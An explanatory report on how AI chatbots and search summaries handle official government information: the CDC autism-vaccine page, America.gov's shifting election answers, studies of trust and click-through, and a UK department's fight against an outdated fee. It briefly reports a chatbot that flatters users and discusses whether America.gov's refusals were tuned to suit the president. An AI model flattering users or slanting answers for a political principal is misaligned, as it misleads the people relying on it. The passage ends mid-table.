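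The CDC has a narrow point, because much of the best-known research concerns the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and not every vaccine that babies receive. But no research can completely rule out a link between vaccines and autism, as Pezzulo points out. In *Measles, Mumps, Rubella Vaccination and Autism* (2019), Hviid, Hansen and colleagues followed 657,461 Danish children. The rate of autism among those who had the MMR vaccine was 0.93 times the rate among those who didn't, with a 95% interval of 0.85 to 1.02. The data are compatible with anything from a 15% lower rate to a 2% higher one. A larger study would narrow this range, but it could never exclude a very small increase, such as 0.01%.

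The government hasn't found new evidence to justify the wording. In August 2026, nine months after the change, *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reported that Kennedy's closed-door research had not yet produced evidence of a link. By then, Trump had issued an order on childhood vaccines and publicly blamed them for a rise in autism. The same month, *RFK Jr.'s Falsehood-Filled CNN Interview* (Yandell, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) listed autism and vaccination among the subjects on which Kennedy had made false, misleading or baseless claims.

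### When a faithful answer misleads

Suppose the mother of a two-month-old asks a chatbot whether vaccines cause autism. The table compares three possible answers with the CDC's new text.

| Answer | Faithful to the CDC's text? | What the mother is likely to conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccines do not cause autism. | No, it contradicts the text | The vaccines carry no risk of autism, which is what the evidence supports |
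| Studies have not ruled out that infant vaccines cause autism. | Yes | There is a real chance that they do |
| The CDC states that studies have not ruled out a link. Medical bodies reject this and cite more than 40 studies that found none. | The first sentence is, but the page doesn't support the second | The government and doctors disagree, and the doctors have evidence |

The second answer is the most faithful to the CDC's text and also the most misleading. It would get full marks in a test that treated that text as the only authority, as Majithia and colleagues treated GOV.UK. The first answer would fail, and the third would lose marks for including the doctors' response. The third answer is the best for the mother, but a chatbot that uses only government sources can't cite the American Academy of Pediatrics directly.

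The model might still find the evidence, because the National Library of Medicine, a federal body, runs PubMed, a public database with summaries of many of these studies. But the retrieval step has to select those summaries, and a CDC page about autism and vaccines matches the mother's question much more closely than the summary of a Danish study does.

Official sources within one government can also disagree about simpler things. When the Associated Press (AP) asked about the Pentagon, America.gov called it the headquarters of the Department of Defense, according to Stan, although Trump has rebranded the department as the Department of War.

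An official page is the best evidence only of what the agency decides, such as which vaccines the CDC recommends. A CDC page is not the best evidence of whether those vaccines cause autism, because the agency can't decide that.

In January 2026 the CDC cut the number of vaccinations it recommended for all children from 17 to 11. "The CDC recommends 11 vaccinations for every child" accurately reports that decision, but "Every child needs 11 vaccinations" is a medical judgement, and the American Academy of Pediatrics disagreed with it. A model can turn the first statement into the second by shortening it. On a disputed subject, a summary that leaves out "the CDC recommends" presents one side's opinion as settled.

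The official position may also change again. Viral Truths, a site that collects vaccine news, lists several disputes from October 2026. The administration asked an appeals court to overturn a ruling that had blocked Kennedy's choices for an important vaccine advisory panel. New York and Vermont joined more than a dozen states already challenging his vaccine decisions in court. A chatbot could repeat the current schedule accurately without mentioning that a court might soon change it.

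Letting the model overrule the CDC whenever its output contradicts the agency would be risky, because models make mistakes too and nobody has given them the authority to settle medical disputes. It is safer to attribute the claim to the agency and add that the main medical bodies disagree, though that means relaxing the promise to use only government sources. Leaving the dispute out is also risky, since KFF's *AI in Health Care Moves Toward More Autonomous Roles* (2026) describes research suggesting that people are more willing to share false claims attributed to an authoritative source.

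### Answers about the 2020 election

On other subjects, the same restriction led America.gov to contradict the president who launched it. Trump wrongly claims to have won the 2020 election, but on launch day the chatbot answered that official federal assessments "did not find fraud at a scale that changed the outcome", according to *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), an AFP story carried by The Straits Times. It also confirmed that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii, contradicting a conspiracy theory that Trump had promoted for years. The official records on these points were accurate, so answers that followed them were accurate too.

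AFP reported that the chatbot stopped answering some political questions a day later. Other reporters got less consistent results. In *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, Lotz (2026) compared her results with those of colleagues at the news site Axios, and Stan relayed AP's findings.

| When | Who asked | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September | AFP, Axios and AP | Facts about the 2020 election |
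| 29 September, while Trump was still speaking | AP | The site began refusing political questions |
| 30 September, about 9:15 a.m. | Lotz | Refusals on the election, the Capitol attack of 6 January 2021 and Obama's birthplace |
| 30 September | An Axios colleague in Arkansas | Biden won in 2020 |
| 30 September | AFP | A refusal on election fraud, but an answer on inflation |
| 30 September, by the time Axios published that afternoon | Lotz | Facts again on all three subjects |

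The chatbot answered some questions and refused others on both days. Its answer about inflation was as unwelcome to Trump as the others, because it replied that official price data did not support his claim that the country had its worst inflation ever under Joe Biden.

### What might have caused the changes

Nobody outside the government has established why the answers changed. Legum's claim that someone had "censored" the chatbot is an interpretation. The White House said only that the site "will continue to be updated" to give people the most accurate and reliable information. GSA did not immediately answer Lotz's question about the chatbot's guardrails, the rules that limit what it may discuss.

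One possibility is that staff changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a model receives with each question. The refusals fit this explanation, since the chatbot told Lotz that it did not provide "political commentary, including election results". The developers had also prepared a special response for anyone who typed "play Minecraft", a rewritten version of the poem that ends the video game. Stan describes it as an Easter egg, or hidden joke. So the developers could give particular subjects special treatment, though this doesn't show that they did so with the election.

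The refusals may also have been due to chance. David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the federal government's personnel agency, told Lotz that a question might be so close to the limit of what a model treats as too political that the model answers it one time and refuses the next. If each of Lotz's three questions had an even chance of an answer, she would still get three refusals about one time in eight. An editor in New Jersey then asked the same questions and also got refusals. At the same odds, six refusals in a row would happen only about once in 64 attempts, if the responses were independent.

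The refusals that Lotz and the editor received may not have been independent. America.gov says it may cache some answers, storing them and showing them again for up to two hours, so the editor could have received refusals already produced for Lotz. Caching can spread a refusal or delay the effect of a change, but it cannot produce the first refusal.

Gemini and Grok may also answer the same question differently. Wording seems to matter too. In Florida, an Axios reporter sometimes got different responses when he asked who won than when he asked what federal sources said about who won. But wording doesn't explain AFP's experience, because its reporters asked the same question on both days.

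Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an organisation that evaluates AI, told Lotz that chance could explain the pattern, but that the guardrails could also be shaping answers to suit the president or his party. The public evidence doesn't show which explanation is right. The continued answers about inflation count against a broad effort to protect Trump from contradiction, but not against a narrow instruction about elections. The return of the answers on Wednesday afternoon could mean that staff reversed a change after the publicity, or that they had never made one.

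### Changes without a public record

The government's change to the autism page was much easier to document. Archived copies preserve the old wording, Techdirt reported the change within days, and Pezzulo could quote the new sentence eight months later. Anyone can compare the two versions and criticise the CDC for a specific decision.

The public record of America.gov's answers on 29 and 30 September consists largely of reporters' screenshots, which show the responses but not the model, the hidden instructions or whether the text came from a cache. The chatbot told Lotz that it could not share its internal instructions. GSA would have needed to confirm any description it gave, because a model can describe its own instructions incorrectly.

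Reporters noticed these changes because many of them were asking the same famous question on the same day. Far fewer people ask how a part-time job affects a disability payment, and they ask at different times. If the answer changed overnight, each person would see only one version and have no reason to suspect a change. A claimant who relied on the earlier answer might struggle to prove what it was unless she had saved it. The NHS librarians' advice to record each answer suits professionals but is a lot to expect of someone claiming a benefit.

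An AI's answer to the same question can change for at least three reasons that look the same to the user. An agency may have edited the source page, the operator may have changed the model or its instructions, or the model may have produced a different answer from the same inputs. Only an edit to the source page is likely to leave a public trace, and the user has to know which page to check to find it.

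GSA could make the other two visible by publishing dated versions of the instructions and showing, beside each answer, which model wrote it and when the source page last changed. It could also ask the chatbot the same set of questions every day, perhaps 20 times each, and publish the results. If refusals on one question rose from 1 in 20 to 19 in 20 overnight, chance would be very unlikely to explain the change. Repeating each question would also improve a test like Gounder's, which CBS published while the political answers were still changing.

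## Whether readers check the source and what they believe

Readers could catch many of the errors described so far by opening the source page. GOV.UK Chat's answer about the winter fuel payment, for example, came with a link to the right guidance. But browsing records suggest that few people follow such links.

### How often people click

Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the March 2025 web browsing of 900 US adults who had installed tracking software for the Pew Research Center, an American research organisation. The participants made 68,879 different Google searches, about 18% of which produced an AI Overview. The table shows what they did next, as a share of visits to the results page.

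| Next action | AI Overview on the page | No AI Overview |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a source cited in the AI Overview | 1% | – |
| Clicked an ordinary result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

The 1% figure may be too low. The researchers collected the results pages on 10 and 11 April, up to six weeks after the searches, and recorded only the first three links in each AI Overview. Google changes these links so often that some people may have clicked links that had disappeared by then. Still, even a figure several times higher would be a small minority. Phone users may not have seen any links, because Google sometimes hides the sources on small screens until the reader taps "Show more".

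Browsing records can't establish that AI Overviews cause people to click less. The summaries appear more often when people search for the answer to a question, and people may need fewer websites to answer a question than to plan a holiday. The differences in clicking remained after Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for the length and form of the search and for each person's habits, but searches can differ in other ways.

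Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, tested the cause with a randomised experiment. In January 2026 they recruited 1,065 Americans who used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer, and had them install a browser extension for two weeks. For 396 people the extension only recorded what they did, while for another 374 it removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. More than 95% of people in these two groups noticed no change or weren't sure.

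| Searches that triggered an AI Overview | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to outside websites per search, excluding adverts | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches with no such click | 72% | 54% |

AI Overviews therefore cut these clicks by 38% and raised the number of searches without a click by 33%. A June revision of *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026), reported by the marketing news site PPC Land, changed the figures to 39.8% and 34.5%. On searches that triggered no AI Overview, the two groups clicked about equally often, which is good evidence that the summaries caused the difference.

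The 33% is a relative increase. Out of 100 searches, 54 would have ended without a visit to a website anyway, and the AI Overview added 18 more. People were already relying on the results page, where an ordinary result shows only a line or two of the source page. The change came almost entirely from AI Overviews at the top of the page, and those lower down made no difference to clicks.

The links inside AI Overviews drew about 8% of all clicks, according to Agarwal and Sen. If that share applies to searches with an AI Overview, people clicked a cited source about three times in every 100 such searches. This is higher than Pew's figure, but by either figure, when an AI Overview leaves out a qualification, the great majority of readers won't find it by following the citation.

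A third group, of 295 people, had all their searches redirected to AI Mode, Google's conversational search. They clicked through to websites even less, 0.36 times per search compared with 0.52 for the group with ordinary Google. Many of them gave up or found a way round the redirection, so those who stayed may not be typical.

### When no click is a good sign

Fewer clicks don't necessarily mean worse understanding. Someone who wants a filing deadline and gets the right date has no reason to open the page. Search engineers call this "good abandonment". Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) warn in *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* that clicks alone can't identify a successful search, since a click may lead to a useless page. They propose judging the whole session instead.

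That is a fair objection to treating every lost click as a harm, but a convincing wrong answer can also end a search. The parent who is wrongly told that tax-free childcare has no relevant income limit will leave as satisfied as one who got a correct answer, and her browsing would look the same.

Satisfaction ratings also don't show whether anyone came away with a false belief. Agarwal and Sen's participants rated their satisfaction with Google, the quality of its information and the ease of finding it at about 4 out of 5 whether or not they saw AI Overviews, so the summaries didn't measurably improve satisfaction. In the GOV.UK pilots, people were about as satisfied with a less accurate version of the chatbot as with a later one.

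Agarwal and Sen also found that people who clicked stayed on the websites about as long whether or not their search results included AI Overviews. If the summaries had mainly prevented pointless visits, the remaining visits should have been longer on average. This is weak evidence that some of the lost visits were useful.

### Whether links raise trust

A reader who never opens a link may still take it as a sign that the answer is sound. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested this on 4,927 US adults in March and April 2024. Each person read Google's AI answers to nine searches, on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines, and rated each answer for accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness. Li and Aral combined these ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7. Everyone read the same text, but its presentation varied.

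| Presentation | Compared with | Difference in trust |
|---|---|---|
| AI answer with links | AI answer without links | +0.09 |
| One of the links replaced by a bad one | All links valid | −0.02, not significant |
| Passages coloured to mark confirmed and doubtful statements | No colouring | −0.16 |
| Only doubtful passages coloured | Both kinds coloured | −0.34 |
| Google's account of how the feature works, with its pros and cons | No account | −0.01, not significant |

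Links made people trust an answer slightly more, by less than a tenth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely ratings are spread). Links also made people somewhat more willing to share the answer with a friend (+0.12).

Li and Aral conclude that links raise trust even when they are wrong, but they tested this narrowly. They replaced only one link in each of seven answers and kept the other links. The new link was broken in five answers and led to an irrelevant page in two. Across all seven, the 95% interval for the change in trust runs from about −0.05 to +0.01, so one bad link probably removed at most about half of the trust that links add.

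The two irrelevant links are the closest to misattribution, and their interval runs from about −0.14 to +0.12. An irrelevant link could therefore have eliminated the whole increase in trust without the experiment detecting it.

Google itself made a mistake in its answer about government policies to fight inflation. The answer included raising public spending and cutting taxes, which are remedies for falling prices, and cited an article about fighting deflation. People who saw this answer with its links trusted it significantly more than people who saw it without them. This is only one topic out of nine, but the links increased trust in a wrong answer even though the title of the cited article revealed the mistake.

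Spending more time on an answer didn't seem to help readers judge it. They spent about six seconds longer on each answer when it had links, and they spent the most time on the first answer they saw. But a bad link in that first answer had no clear effect on how much they trusted the answer.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) got a partly different result in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*. They had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each reply from 1 to 10. Each reply had zero, one or five citations. Some people got citations to relevant web pages, while others got citations to pages taken from someone else's questions.

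Citations raised trust, but five raised it no more than one did. Random citations raised it less than relevant ones, so some readers evidently noticed a problem. They had a better chance of noticing than Li and Aral's participants, because every citation was random and readers could see the web address by hovering over the number. Readers can more easily spot a link to a page about mumps in an answer about housing benefit than a link to the wrong housing page.

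Participants checked citations on just under 10% of the replies that had any (193 of 1,976), and more than half of participants never checked one. Those who did check trusted the reply less on average. Ding and colleagues take this as a sign that people check when they already have doubts. If so, readers would be unlikely to catch plausible errors, which don't raise doubts. But checking could also have caused the doubts, especially when the citation was random.

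The effect was again small. Based on the published test, the number of citations accounts for less than 1% of the variation in trust. The test treats each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

### Official names and warnings

An official name may affect what readers believe more than a link does. Some of the first users of GOV.UK Chat dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted GOV.UK. To measure the name's effect, researchers would have to show people the same answer with and without the name, and there may be no published experiment that does this.

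*Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025), a closely related study, compares how students and employees see their university's own chatbot, which displays the university's logo and colours, with how they see ChatGPT. The researchers predicted that people would trust the university's chatbot more, and that the gap would be wider among those who trust the university. The same predictions are reasonable for a tax office's chatbot. But the two chatbots in the study differ in more than their branding, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of a logo.

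Researchers have tested warnings more, and general warnings have little effect. Li and Aral showed one group Google's own description of its AI answers, which listed misinterpretation and factual errors as drawbacks. Overall trust didn't change, but people who had never used generative AI trusted the answers more after reading it. Google also promised "high-quality web results" in the description, so a reader could take the description as reassurance.

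Colouring the doubtful passages had a much larger effect, and in the intended direction. Unlike a notice that AI can make mistakes, colouring shows readers which sentence to doubt. However, trust also fell when other passages were marked as confirmed, and people spent about five seconds less on each coloured answer, so the colours may have put them off reading instead of making them read more carefully. Colouring would also miss a qualification that the answer left out, because there is no sentence to colour.

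A reader can also trust a chatbot less and still follow its advice. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), participants discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that tended to flatter them. A label that only identified the chatbot as an AI had no detectable effect. Labels that disclosed the flattery lowered trust in the chatbot by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, but had little effect on how far its advice swayed participants. Asking about a quarrel is very different from asking about a pension rule, where the reader has no opinion for the chatbot to flatter. The result is still a reason to doubt any warning whose designers have tested only whether it lowers trust.

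*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) examines how to tell people about the risks of health chatbots. Its measures include trust in the chatbot, trust compared with ordinary search, and confidence in deciding when to rely on the chatbot. Greater confidence would be good only if people also got better at spotting bad answers, which would have to be measured separately.

The Guardian complained that Google hid its health warning below "Show more". Moving the warning to the top would let people see it, but on this evidence a general notice would change few people's beliefs.

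### One-sided summaries

People's opinions move towards the view in an AI summary, whatever they think of AI. Xu, Dash and colleagues showed this in a study of 2,004 US adults in April 2025 (*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, 2025). Each person looked at a mock search results page about raw milk, fluoride in water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. The page had 12 results: four emphasised benefits, four emphasised harms and four were neutral.

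Four fifths of the participants also saw a 100-word AI summary of those results. The researchers had told the model to cover only the benefits or only the harms. The raw milk summary, for example, listed help with digesting lactose, protection against allergies and support for the immune system, but did not mention infection. All participants then answered questions on six-point scales. The table compares those who saw a summary with those who did not, and a positive number means that those who saw one responded more favourably to the product or practice.

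| | Benefits-only summary | Harms-only summary |
|---|---|---|
| Overall opinion | +0.38 | −0.40 |
| Intention to use it | +0.15, not significant | −0.35 |
| Views on policy | +0.06, not significant | −0.34 |

Each shift in opinion is about a quarter of a standard deviation, roughly three times the effect of adding links in Li and Aral's experiment. That is modest for one person but considerable across the many people who see the feature.

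The summaries contained nothing that wasn't in the results below them, and people spent about the same time on the page with or without a summary. Readers' opinions still moved towards the half of the evidence in the summary, even though the other half was on the same screen. This weakens the usual defence of AI Overviews, which is that readers can look further down for the rest.

Summaries that mentioned only benefits had more effect on people who knew little about the subject and on people who trusted AI in general. People who ask about an unfamiliar illness or government benefit are almost always in the first group.

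The experiment has limits. Participants hadn't chosen to search for the topic, couldn't click on the results, and answered the questions right after reading. No group saw a balanced summary, so the comparison with no summary combines the effect of having a summary with the effect of leaving out half the evidence. The two one-sided groups can still be compared with each other, because they differed only in which half of the evidence the summary included. Their opinions ended up 0.77 points apart, about half a standard deviation.

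### Decisions with a chatbot's help

An opinion about raw milk may never lead to a decision. Bean and colleagues (2026), at Oxford, studied something closer to a decision by giving 1,298 members of the public ten medical scenarios. Some people used one of three language models, and a control group used none of them. The updated version of *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs* (2024) summarises the results. People with a model were no better than the control group at choosing the right level of care, and they were worse at identifying the relevant conditions. The same models did well on their own.

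Much of the trouble arose because people gave the models incomplete information and had difficulty using the suggestions they received. A chatbot that passes a medical test can therefore still give poor advice to a patient who leaves out an important symptom, just as a benefits chatbot can give poor advice to someone who doesn't mention her savings. The scenarios were simulated, however, and a person in real pain might describe it more fully or ring a doctor instead.

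Medical training doesn't remove the problem. *Exploring patient trust* also describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, in which 50 doctors diagnosed cases using their usual resources, with or without a language model. The model did well alone but didn't significantly improve the doctors' reasoning.

Other users do better with an AI answer when it is right. In a randomised experiment, caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles answered questions for which experts had verified the correct answers. Those without a chatbot got 49% right. The researchers showed the others chatbot suggestions and varied the share that were correct from 53% to 100%. Caseworkers whose suggestions were at least 96% accurate got about 76% right, 27 percentage points more than those without a chatbot. Nava, a company that builds a chatbot for caseworkers, describes a trial with 125 participants that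 is probably the same one.

This is the strongest evidence in favour of AI answers, because it compares them with what people manage unaided. People misread official pages too, which critics of chatbots sometimes overlook. Liu and colleagues' volunteers had a search engine and as much time as they wanted, and still got about 7% of public-sector questions wrong. For a caseworker who would otherwise be wrong half the time, a chatbot with a few faults could be a large improvement.

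But an incorrect chatbot suggestion cut caseworkers' accuracy by two thirds on the easiest questions, which most could answer unaided. If 90 caseworkers in 100 knew an answer, only about 30 would still give it after seeing a wrong one. Caseworkers handle clients' problems for a living, yet many gave up a correct answer because a chatbot contradicted it. A member of the public checking a rule for the first time has less knowledge to weigh against the chatbot's answer.

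Even with nearly perfect suggestions, the caseworkers got about a quarter of the questions wrong, so they must also have rejected or misunderstood many correct suggestions. They trusted the chatbot too much in some cases and too little in others. A warning that lowers trust in every answer would reduce the first error but increase the second.

### Belief after a dropped qualification

None of these experiments measured what people believe after reading an AI answer that omits a qualification from an official page, and possibly no published study has. The experiments with one-sided summaries come closest, and they suggest that readers don't make up for what a summary leaves out, even when the missing information is in front of them. But a reader may know that raw milk is controversial and discount a glowing summary of it, while someone who reads "the grant pays £200 a year to people aged 66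 or over" can't tell from that sentence that care-home residents are excluded.

Li and Aral's study accidentally included a misleading answer. Google's answer about how often adults need vaccines recommended a tetanus booster every ten years for people aged 19 to 26, although the article it cited recommended the booster for a much wider age range. A 50-year-old could conclude that she didn't need one. Every participant read the answer, but they rated only how much they trusted it and whether they would share it, so the study didn't measure what they believed about boosters. Li and Aral also left the answer out of their comparison of good and bad links because they had no accurate version of it.

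A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could ask people to imagine being 70 and living in a care home, then show each person either the heating grant's official page, a complete AI answer or an AI answer without the exceptions. Each person would then say whether they can claim the grant. Researchers could also put a government logo on half of the AI answers to measure the effect of the official name.

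## A wrong government fee and what page owners can do

Since few readers open the source page, its owner may be the first to notice an error in an AI answer. *How we're preventing AI misinformation at DBT* (Di Tunno and Starr, 2026), published by the UK's Department for Business and Trade (DBT) in April 2026, shows an AI Overview for the search "how much does it cost to set up a charity UK". The Overview gave the cost as £40 by post or £13 online. Since 1 February, forming a company had cost £124 by post or £100 online, so someone who needed to form one and had budgeted for the lower figures would be £84 short by post or £87 short online.

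A participant in the department's user research blamed the government rather than Google, and wondered what else the government had that was "designed to trip you up".

### Outdated, and about companies

The answer was out of date and confused setting up a charity with forming a company. Companies House, which registers UK companies, has raised its fees twice since the spring of 2024. The table compares its current fees with the earlier ones in ICAEW's *New Companies House fees bring jump in costs for services*.

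| Fee | Before 1 May 2024 | From 1 May 2024 | From 1 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forming a company online | £12 | £50 | £100 |
| Forming a company by post | £40 | £71 | £124 |
| Annual confirmation statement online | £13 | £34 | £50 |
| Annual confirmation statement by post | £40 | £62 | £110 |

The £40 was therefore almost two years out of date. The £13 is harder to explain, because forming a company online cost £12 before the first increase, as the law firm Wrigleys confirms in *Companies House fees increasing from 1 May 2024* (2024). £13 and £40 were the old fees for the confirmation statement, which companies file every year. Google's model may have given the fees for this annual form instead of those for forming a company, or it may have combined figures from pages of different ages.

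Even the current company fee is the wrong answer for many charity founders, because only one of the four common structures in GOV.UK's guide *Set up a charity*, the charitable company, has to register with Companies House. A charitable incorporated organisation registers with the Charity Commission instead, and the guide mentions no fee for that. A village group that expects to raise £3,000 a year could form an unincorporated association and register with neither body, because its income would be below the Charity Commission's £5,000 threshold.

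DBT's own correction has the same fault, because it updates the company fee but leaves out that the fee applies to only one of the four structures. An AI Overview that repeated the correction word for word would still mislead the village group. A model could avoid this by asking which structure the founder has in mind, or by stating which structure the fee applies to.

### Why the old page was still there

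Di Tunno and Starr trace the figures to a GOV.UK page, which they don't name, that mentioned charities but nobody used or maintained. The main page on registering a company was correct. But people now ask narrower questions, and AI search looks for text that matches those questions, so a page that ordinary searchers never reached can match a question about charities better than a general page about companies.

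The current charity guide may have contributed to the error, because it gives no fee and leaves readers to find it at Companies House. An older copy of *Set up a charity*, on the tax authority's website, gives a fee of £40 for registering a charitable company by post. The old text is arguably a better match for a search that combines "cost" and "charity". There is no evidence that Google used this copy, which doesn't contain the £13 figure, but old government text is evidently still online in more than one place.

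*Content isn't static* (Wilson, 2026) explains why departments leave such pages online. When the government reorganises its departments, a page can keep DBT's label after responsibility for the subject has moved elsewhere. Wilson used GOV.UK's publishing data to look for likely owners and then asked colleagues. Many recognised the subject but not the page, and they were reluctant to remove something they hadn't created, so the default was to keep it. That did little damage when hardly anyone found these pages, but an AI answer can now show an old figure to everyone who asks.

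### Removing old pages

DBT first looked for guidance pages that had gone five years without an update, had fewer than 11 views in that time and had no current owner. It found 150 straight away.

The department considered marking each page as withdrawn with a banner. It decided against this because people in its research had skipped such banners, and because it wanted to be sure that AI systems wouldn't use the text. The Charity Commission's *Registering as a charity*, a factsheet for members of Parliament, shows the risk of relying on a notice. Every page has a notice that the content is no longer current, but the full text remains, including an average registration time of 28 working days. A system that splits the document into passages could give a model that figure without the notice.

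DBT instead redirected the old addresses, including to the National Archives. People who follow an old link can still see the historical text, but no longer on a live GOV.UK page. A reader asked in the comments whether AI crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for AI systems, can also read the archive, and nobody from the department has replied there. If crawlers can read it, the old fee could reappear in AI answers with the National Archives as its source.

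The audit's criteria make it fairly safe to remove a page, but they also miss many outdated ones. Suppose a page last edited in March 2024 gave the correct company fee. The figure became wrong less than two months later, but the page won't have gone five years without an update until 2029. Also, 150 pages are only about 0.02% of the 700,000 that GOV.UK had in February 2024, though they are a larger share of DBT's own pages.

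### Keeping the other pages right

DBT is testing a plan to review pages worth keeping at least every six months with the departments and regulators responsible for the rules. A grey box shows readers that the page is up to date and when the next review is due. Everyone in the user research so far said the box made them more likely to use and trust the page. People reading an AI Overview won't see the box, so they benefit only if the review keeps the page's text correct.

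Six months is a long time for a wrong fee to stay online, and departments often know about a change in advance. Wrigleys published the new Companies House fees eight days before they took effect in 2024, so page owners could have prepared their corrections by then.

DBT is also writing "signposting" pages, which bring together all the rules for one task, such as commercial brewing, when several public bodies have each published some of them. Leary (2025) explains in *How AI-ready content can boost policy effectiveness* that a question typed into a chatbot expresses a need, and that a page organised around that question is easier for the system to find and use.

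In the charity guide, this could mean adding two sentences: "A charitable company costs £100 to register online or £124 by post. The other structures don't register with Companies House." Because the fee and its condition are side by side, software that divides the page into passages would probably keep them together. But every copy of a fee is another place to update. The page that gave Google the wrong fee may once have been a helpful copy like this.

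The only measured effect DBT has reported concerns Microsoft's Copilot. Before DBT published a signposting page on letting out a holiday home, Copilot answered that owners must have an energy performance rating of E or higher. Afterwards, it answered that this depends on various factors. The new answer is better because it restores a missing qualification. But this is one question to one product, and Copilot's answers can change for other reasons. Di Tunno and Starr don't report whether Google's answer about charities has improved.

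A better test would be to ask several AI products the same questions many times before and after DBT changes a page, including some questions about pages DBT leaves alone. If answers improved only where the pages had changed, the new text would be the likely cause.

DBT is buying software that tracks which of its pages appear in AI answers and where those answers are inaccurate. It also counts visitors who arrive from ChatGPT, Perplexity and AI Overviews, though this misses anyone who reads an answer without clicking. Staff have noticed that AI systems sometimes take figures from press releases after the main guidance has changed. A release announcing a £50 fee would have been correct in May 2024, and a careful human reader would see the date and check for anything newer.

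All this work takes staff. Broome (2026), in a post also called *How we're preventing AI misinformation at DBT*, praises the work but calls the prospect a nightmare for charities with at most one content designer. A small charity could still check its five or ten most important facts in the main AI products whenever one of them changes.

### Keeping a page out of search

A site owner can also add a "noindex" instruction to a page's code to tell search engines to leave the page out of their results. With the "nosnippet" instruction, Google can still list the page but can't show an extract or use its text in an AI Overview. A related instruction applies the same limits to a marked part of the page. PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt-out rights today* describes another control, Google-Extended, which covers the training of Google's AI models. It doesn't keep a page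 out of AI Overviews.

A "noindex" instruction is a sensible stopgap for a forgotten page with an old fee while a department looks for the page's owner. It works only after Google visits the page again, and Google can't read it if the site blocks its crawler. It also doesn't remove anything a model has already learned in training.

Using the same instruction on a correct page would do harm. If Companies House withheld its list of fees, Google could still answer from the ICAEW or Wrigleys articles, which both give the outdated 2024 fee of £50 for forming a company online. The page with the current fee would be missing from the results.

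A public body publishes a fee so that people will know it, whereas a newspaper may have good reasons to withhold its articles from AI crawlers, because it needs visitors to earn money and can bargain over payment. Leary reports that visits to GOV.UK from ChatGPT grew by 346% between January and September 2025, and estimates that 3.4 million ChatGPT sessions that year involved people using content related to DBT. Leary gives no starting number for the growth, but many people were clearly reaching official information this way. The web agency Numiko warns in *Do public bodies have a duty to ensure LLM answers are correct?* that blocking AI crawlers stops models from picking up a site's latest changes. Numiko sells help with AI search, but its warning is sound.

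### New rules for Google in the UK

On 3 June 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, imposed requirements on how Google uses other people's pages in AI answers. Most of these requirements took effect on 3 December. The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* defines a publisher as any party that makes content available on the web, so a government department or charity has the same rights as a newspaper.

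Google must let publishers withhold their content both from the training of its models and from "grounding", which means using web pages to write or check an answer. It can't rank their pages lower in ordinary results for doing so. This should be a better option than "nosnippet", which also removes the extract from ordinary results. Google must already offer the control over grounding in search for whole sections of a site, and has until 3 March 2027 to offer it for single pages. DBT could then withhold an old press release from AI Overviews and leave the current guidance available.

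Google must also take "reasonable steps" to credit sources clearly and accurately, and give users in the UK a clear way to reach them. This is weaker than some publishers wanted. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) explains why the regulator dropped a reference to factuality metrics, which would have measured how accurate the answers were. The regulator accepted that AI answers can't always be completely accurate, and that publishing the metrics could put Google at a disadvantage if its competitors didn't have to. Google must still explain how it ensures and measures factuality, so outsiders should learn how it checks its answers but not how often they are wrong.

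The CMA also refused to require a special complaints process for misattribution. Google's index covers several billion websites, and the CMA thought that even a fraction of them would generate too many complaints to handle. It noted that an unhappy publisher can withdraw the affected content. That is poor advice for a department whose correct page Google has misrepresented, because Google would then answer from someone else's page. According to the CMA's *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026), Google does have to explain how publishers can flag inaccurate or missing attribution. DBT can therefore report a misattribution, but Google may not correct it.

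These rules wouldn't have prevented the charity answer. If Google took the fee from an old GOV.UK page and linked to that page, it credited the source accurately. Google must now also give publishers data on how often their content appears in AI features and how often people click on it, which could help more. If Google breaks the figures down by page, DBT could find pages that AI Overviews use but nobody visits. DBT's own audit can't identify these pages because it counts only visits.

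Decision Marketing's *CMA forces Google to give publishers greater control* reports that publishers complained about AI Overviews to British and EU authorities in July 2025. The European Commission is investigating whether Google's use of online content for AI breaks competition rules, and the inquiry was still open when the CMA announced its decision in June. Like the CMA's rules, the inquiry concerns Google's treatment of publishers, so a finding against Google might give publishers more control or payment without making AI summaries more complete.

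### What 115 health organisations want

On 2 November 2026, 115 UK organisations, including Cancer Research UK, Macmillan Cancer Support and the British Heart Foundation, published an open letter to the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan. They were concerned about errors like those in Google's health summaries, and asked the government to bring together AI companies, regulators, the health system and patient groups to agree minimum safety standards for AI answers.

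The Patient Information Forum, a membership body for people who work in health information, organised the letter. The forum's *Health organisations raise concerns over AI-generated health information* lists the more specific demands. The table compares four of them with errors and experiments from earlier cases.

| Demand | Where it could help | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
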